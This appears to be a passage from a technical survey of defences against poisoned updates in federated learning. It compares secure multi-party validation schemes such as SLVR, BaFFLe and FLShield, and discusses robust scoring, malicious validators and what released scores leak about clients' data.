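| AlphaFL, fast version | Norm bounds, secret threshold | One of two servers honest, no client colludes with the other | 1 | 100,000 entries, 40 clients: 7.2 s |
| AlphaFL, collusion allowed | Norm bounds, secret threshold | One of two servers honest | Several | 100,000 entries, 40 clients: 111 s |
| TAPAS | Norm bounds, by client proof | One of two servers honest | 1 | 262,144 entries, 100 clients: 0.8 s per client, 10.2 s and 0.5 s for the servers |
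| Franzese and colleagues | RSA, centred clipping, FLTrust | Honest majority in a random committee | 1, more for the committee | 100,000 entries, 1,000 clients: 46 s of processor time for RSA |

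## Using clients' private data for validation

Parties that compute on secret shares can test one client's update on another client's examples. SLVR, by Choi and colleagues, uses secure multi-party computation to score updates on clients' private data in this way, so nobody has to collect a clean dataset for the server.

Choi and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs support only limited checks, such as a bound on an update's L2 norm, and often depend on public validation data. They present SLVR as a way to address both problems.

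### How far the criticism of proofs holds

The first criticism applies to RoFL, ACORN, RiseFL and Armadillo, which prove norm bounds and little else. It does not apply to EIFFeL, whose clients can prove that their updates pass any check written as a public circuit. EIFFeL is instead limited in the data its checks can use, because a prover must know every input to its circuit. A client could in principle prove that its model classifies 100 public images correctly, but if the images belonged to another client, that client would first have to hand them over.

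The second criticism applies only to some checks. The EIFFeL experiments relied on public images, but an operator could set a norm bound from the update norms that clients report, as RoFL does. Clean data are hard to avoid when the operator wants to know whether an update improves the model, because the update's norm doesn't show this.

When the model being tested is public, a validator can prove a test result on its own private examples without revealing them. ZKP-FedEval, by Commey and colleagues, aims to do this, although its circuit never runs the model. Under secure aggregation, only the combined model is public, and a proof about that model can show that a round went wrong but not which client was responsible.

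### Voting on the combined model

Clients can also test the combined model without any proofs, as Andreina, Marson and colleagues proposed in *BaFFLe* (2020). In each round, a random set of clients runs the new model on their own data. Each client compares the model's errors in every class with those of recent models and votes to reject the model if the errors have changed more than usual. If the new model is voted down, the server keeps the old one. The method works with ordinary secure aggregation because it doesn't require inspecting individual updates.

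On the CIFAR-10 photographs and the FEMNIST characters, the votes detected up to 100 per cent of backdoors and rejected fewer than 5 per cent of clean models. The validators held no inputs that triggered the backdoor, but they could detect it because planting it had also changed the model's errors on ordinary inputs. Andreina and colleagues then let the attacker tune its update until the test no longer flagged it on the attacker's own examples. Detection stayed high, which they attribute to the variety of the honest clients' data. An attacker can tune its update against a public reference or test set, but it has to guess what other clients' private data contains.

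Choi and colleagues found a similar advantage for SLVR. In their tests, it outperformed existing methods by up to 50 per cent against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The gain is likely to be smaller in most settings.

A serious drawback of voting on the combined model is that the server must throw away the whole round if clients reject it. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the server would discard 25 out of 500 clean rounds. An attacker with one client in every round could stop training from advancing by submitting an obvious backdoor each time. Malicious validators can also vote down clean models or approve poisoned ones. Andreina and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than half of the clients in a round are malicious, and they choose the number of votes needed for rejection accordingly.

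### Blending updates before the test

Testing only the combined model doesn't show which client sent a harmful update, so validators would have to test each client's model separately. But a validator that receives another client's model can try to reconstruct the training data from it. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "validation subject dilemma" and has validators test blends of clients' models instead.

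In one version, the server starts from a client's update and mixes in a fixed proportion of the other updates, giving similar ones more weight. In the other, it sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. Every validator then reports, for each class, how much a blend lowers the average loss compared with the previous global model. The server ranks the blends by their worst class and keeps the updates behind the top half.

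The change in loss in the worst class is more informative than the average change across classes. If a blend lowers the loss by 0.1 in nine classes and raises it by 0.8 in the tenth, the average loss still falls by 0.01. An attacker who mislabels one class produces this kind of pattern.

Kabir and colleagues report that attacks that reconstruct images from gradients failed on the blends. This doesn't prove that the blends are private, because a better attack might succeed, and a blend made mostly from one client's update still contains much of that update's information. The basic design also relies on an honest server that reads every update, though they describe a version that uses two-party computation to protect clients from a curious server.

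### Scoring a hidden update on hidden examples

Secure multi-party computation removes the need for blends because no validator has to see a model. A committee of a few computing parties can score an update in five steps.

1. The client splits its update into shares and gives one to each member of the committee.
2. Other clients, acting as validators, split some of their examples and labels in the same way.
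3. The committee adds the public model to the shares of the update, which gives shares of the client's new model.
4. It runs this model on the shared examples, compares the predictions with the labels and counts the correct ones, all on shares.
5. It applies a rule to the scores and adds up the shares of the accepted updates. The server learns their sum.

Suppose the public model is (1, 0) and it predicts "positive" when its inner product with an example is above zero. A validator holds a positive example, (3, 1). One client submits the update (1, −2), giving the model (2, −2) and an inner product of 6 − 2 = 4, so the prediction is correct. Another submits (−2, 1), giving the model (−1, 1) and an inner product of −3 + 1 = −2, so the prediction is wrong. The committee computes each inner product from shares with Beaver triples and finds its sign with a secure comparison.

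Validating an update on clients' private data takes far more work than a norm check. Both the weights and the images are secret, so even the network's first layer multiplies secrets by secrets. A first layer with 100 neurons, applied to 100 test images of 784 pixels each, requires 7.84 million products for each update. The parties can reduce the communication by using one large multiplication triple for the whole matrix product, though someone still has to prepare it. They then publish the weights and the images once each in masked form, 156,800 numbers in all, and do the multiplications locally.

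The activations are harder to compress. Each of the 100 neurons needs a comparison for each of the 100 images, so one hidden layer takes 10,000 comparisons per update, or a million for 100 clients. An L2 check between two servers needs one comparison per client. Choi and colleagues timed the accuracy check with committees of three to five parties, and it took longer with larger committees. Their timings appear to be for one update. If so, the work for a round would be that time multiplied by the number of clients, although it could be split across machines.

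Using fewer examples saves time but makes the score less reliable. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy typically varies by chance by about 4 percentage points on 100 random examples and about 1.3 on 1,000. Scoring every update on the same examples cancels part of this noise. Even so, a small test set can reveal an update that severely damages the model far more easily than one that lowers its accuracy by a percentage point or two.

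### Which updates pass

The simplest rule accepts an update if it does not lower accuracy. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) calls this rule brittle when clients' data differ, because an honest update that is useful for its own client's kind of data can lower accuracy on a shared test set. It compares each client's result with those of the others instead. Let g be the change in accuracy that a client's update causes, m the median of these changes, and MAD the median distance from m. The client's score is

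z = (g − m) / (1.4826 · MAD),

where the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the changes follow a normal distribution. Scores beyond 6 in either direction count as 6 or −6. For five clients, with accuracy in percentage points, m might be −0.5 and MAD 1.0.

| Client | Change in accuracy | Score z |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 1.01 |
| B | +0.5 | 0.67 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 |
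| D | −1.0 | −0.34 |
| E | −12.0 | −7.76, counted as −6 |

The simple rule would reject C, D and E, while the relative score flags only E. That system uses a shared test set and computes the scores in the clear, but a committee could apply the same formula to scores on private data. Finding the medians takes few comparisons relative to running the networks. The formula assumes that most clients in the round are honest, because otherwise the attackers determine the median.

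Where the test data come from also affects which honest clients pass. Suppose some clients move from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and one submits an update that raises accuracy on house numbers by 30 points and lowers it on handwriting by 10. If 20 per cent of the test examples are house numbers, overall accuracy changes by 0.2·30 − 0.8·10 = −2 points, so the simple rule of rejecting any update that lowers overall accuracy would reject this one. The update passes only if house numbers make up at least 25 per cent of the test examples.

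In tests by Choi and colleagues, earlier secure systems lost accuracy after this kind of shift in clients' data. SLVR can refresh its validation data from the clients, so its test changes as their data do. A server could refresh public data too, but it would have to notice the shift and find new labelled examples. SLVR has a smaller advantage over a norm bound set from the update lengths clients report, because that bound uses no examples that could go out of date. Refreshing the validation data also does little for a single hospital with unusual patients, since its cases will always be a small part of the test.

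### Validators who poison the test

A validator in FLShield or BaFFLe can report a false result. Secure multi-party computation prevents this because the committee calculates the score, but a validator can still supply false examples, such as sevens labelled as ones. These examples lower the scores of honest updates and raise the score of an update that teaches the model to read sevens as ones.

The damage depends on the malicious validators' share of the examples. Suppose they supply 10 per cent, and the attacker's model is scored as correct on all of these while an honest model is scored as wrong on all of them. If the honest model is 85 per cent accurate on the genuine examples, its score is 0.9·85 = 76.5. A malicious model with 80 per cent accuracy scores 0.9·80 + 10 = 82 and ranks higher. In this worst case, the attacker's model can be up to 11 points less accurate on genuine data and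 still rank higher. Choi and colleagues include poisoned validators among the attacks they consider.

The committee can limit the number of examples per validator so that nobody gains influence by supplying more. It can also calculate each validator's score separately and take the median, which a minority of false scores can shift only slightly. But the median would also ignore an honest validator whose result differs from the others. Suppose an attacker targets rare inputs, such as one airline's planes, and only one client has photographs of them. Only that client's score would reveal the backdoor, and the committee could not distinguish it from a false score. Averaging the scores would preserve this evidence of the backdoor, though heavily diluted, but would also let false scores shift the result.

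Private data help even less against a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern the attacker invented, because no honest client has images with that pattern. The test catches the attack only if planting the backdoor harms the model's accuracy on ordinary images, the side effect that BaFFLe relied on.

Validators' data also need input checks, because a pixel value far outside the normal range could make the committee's arithmetic wrap around and corrupt the scores. Range proofs or shares of binary digits can prevent this, as they do for updates, but they cannot show that a label is correct.

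### What the scores reveal about clients' data

Secure multi-party computation hides everything except its output, which here is a validation score that depends on other clients' data. A malicious client can exploit this by submitting an update whose score reveals something about that data. Suppose several hospitals train a model that predicts readmission, and one submits an update that makes the model predict "readmitted" for every patient. That model's accuracy equals the proportion of readmitted patients in the test data. If the committee releases a score for each validator, the attacker learns every hospital's readmission rate.

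It could also look for a particular patient by training the model to change its answer only for a record like that patient's and seeing whether the number of correct answers changes by one. A norm bound makes such updates harder to build but doesn't rule them out. Choi and colleagues treat the privacy of the outputs as out of scope, so SLVR's guarantee covers the computation but not what a released result discloses. Checks with a public predicate avoid this problem because whether one client's update passes reveals nothing about another client's data.

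Releasing only the decision to accept or reject an update, instead of its exact score, leaks less about the validation data. An exact score on 1,000 examples has 1,001 possible values and can carry about 10 bits of information, while the decision carries at most one. Over 500 rounds, an attacker who controls one client could collect up to about 5,000 bits from scores or 500 from decisions. The committee could also keep the decision secret and multiply rejected updates by zero, as AlphaFL's servers do, but an attacker who submits a large enough update may still be able to tell from the next global model whether the committee accepted it.

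Adding random noise to the scores would obscure each example's contribution, but it would also make good and bad updates harder to tell apart. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest adding noise to EIFFeL's final sum to provide differential privacy, which limits how much any single contribution can affect the released result.

If an honest hospital is rejected after a test on other hospitals' patients, the others can infer from a public list of rejected clients that its patients are unusual. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues propose hiding the malicious clients on EIFFeL's list by adding an equal number of honest ones, so a list of ten would grow to twenty. This would also help hide an honest hospital that had been rejected.

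### What the computing parties hold

If the committee members colluded, they could reconstruct both the updates and the private examples, such as scans and diagnoses. A hospital may need legal permission to send out even shares of patient records. Each validator can limit how much data could be exposed by sharing only a small sample, but this makes the test less reliable.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) gives an example of who might run such a committee. It concerns fleets of vehicles whose updates could reveal where they have been. It replaces the single server with three, run for example by a carmaker, one of its main suppliers and an independent service provider. The system doesn't test updates for poisoning, but it needs the same kind of trust as SLVR's committee because it assumes that the three servers do not collude.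 The paper evaluates protocols for servers that follow the rules and for malicious ones. If the protocol relies on an honest majority, any two of the three servers could rebuild the data. Carmakers and their suppliers already do business together, so the independent provider matters a great deal. Protocols that stay private with only one honest party generally take more computation and communication.

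*PoCQ* (2026), another system, is for federated learning without a server. It doesn't test updates on private data, so validators can't falsify test labels or leak accuracy scores. It uses the hash of the previous block in a shared ledger to assign each client a few others as validators, so clients can't choose their own. Each validator compares an update's length and direction with the median of the updates it holds, which takes a fraction of the time of one training step. However, validators have access to the updates they judge, and they can't tell whether an unusual update makes the model better or worse.
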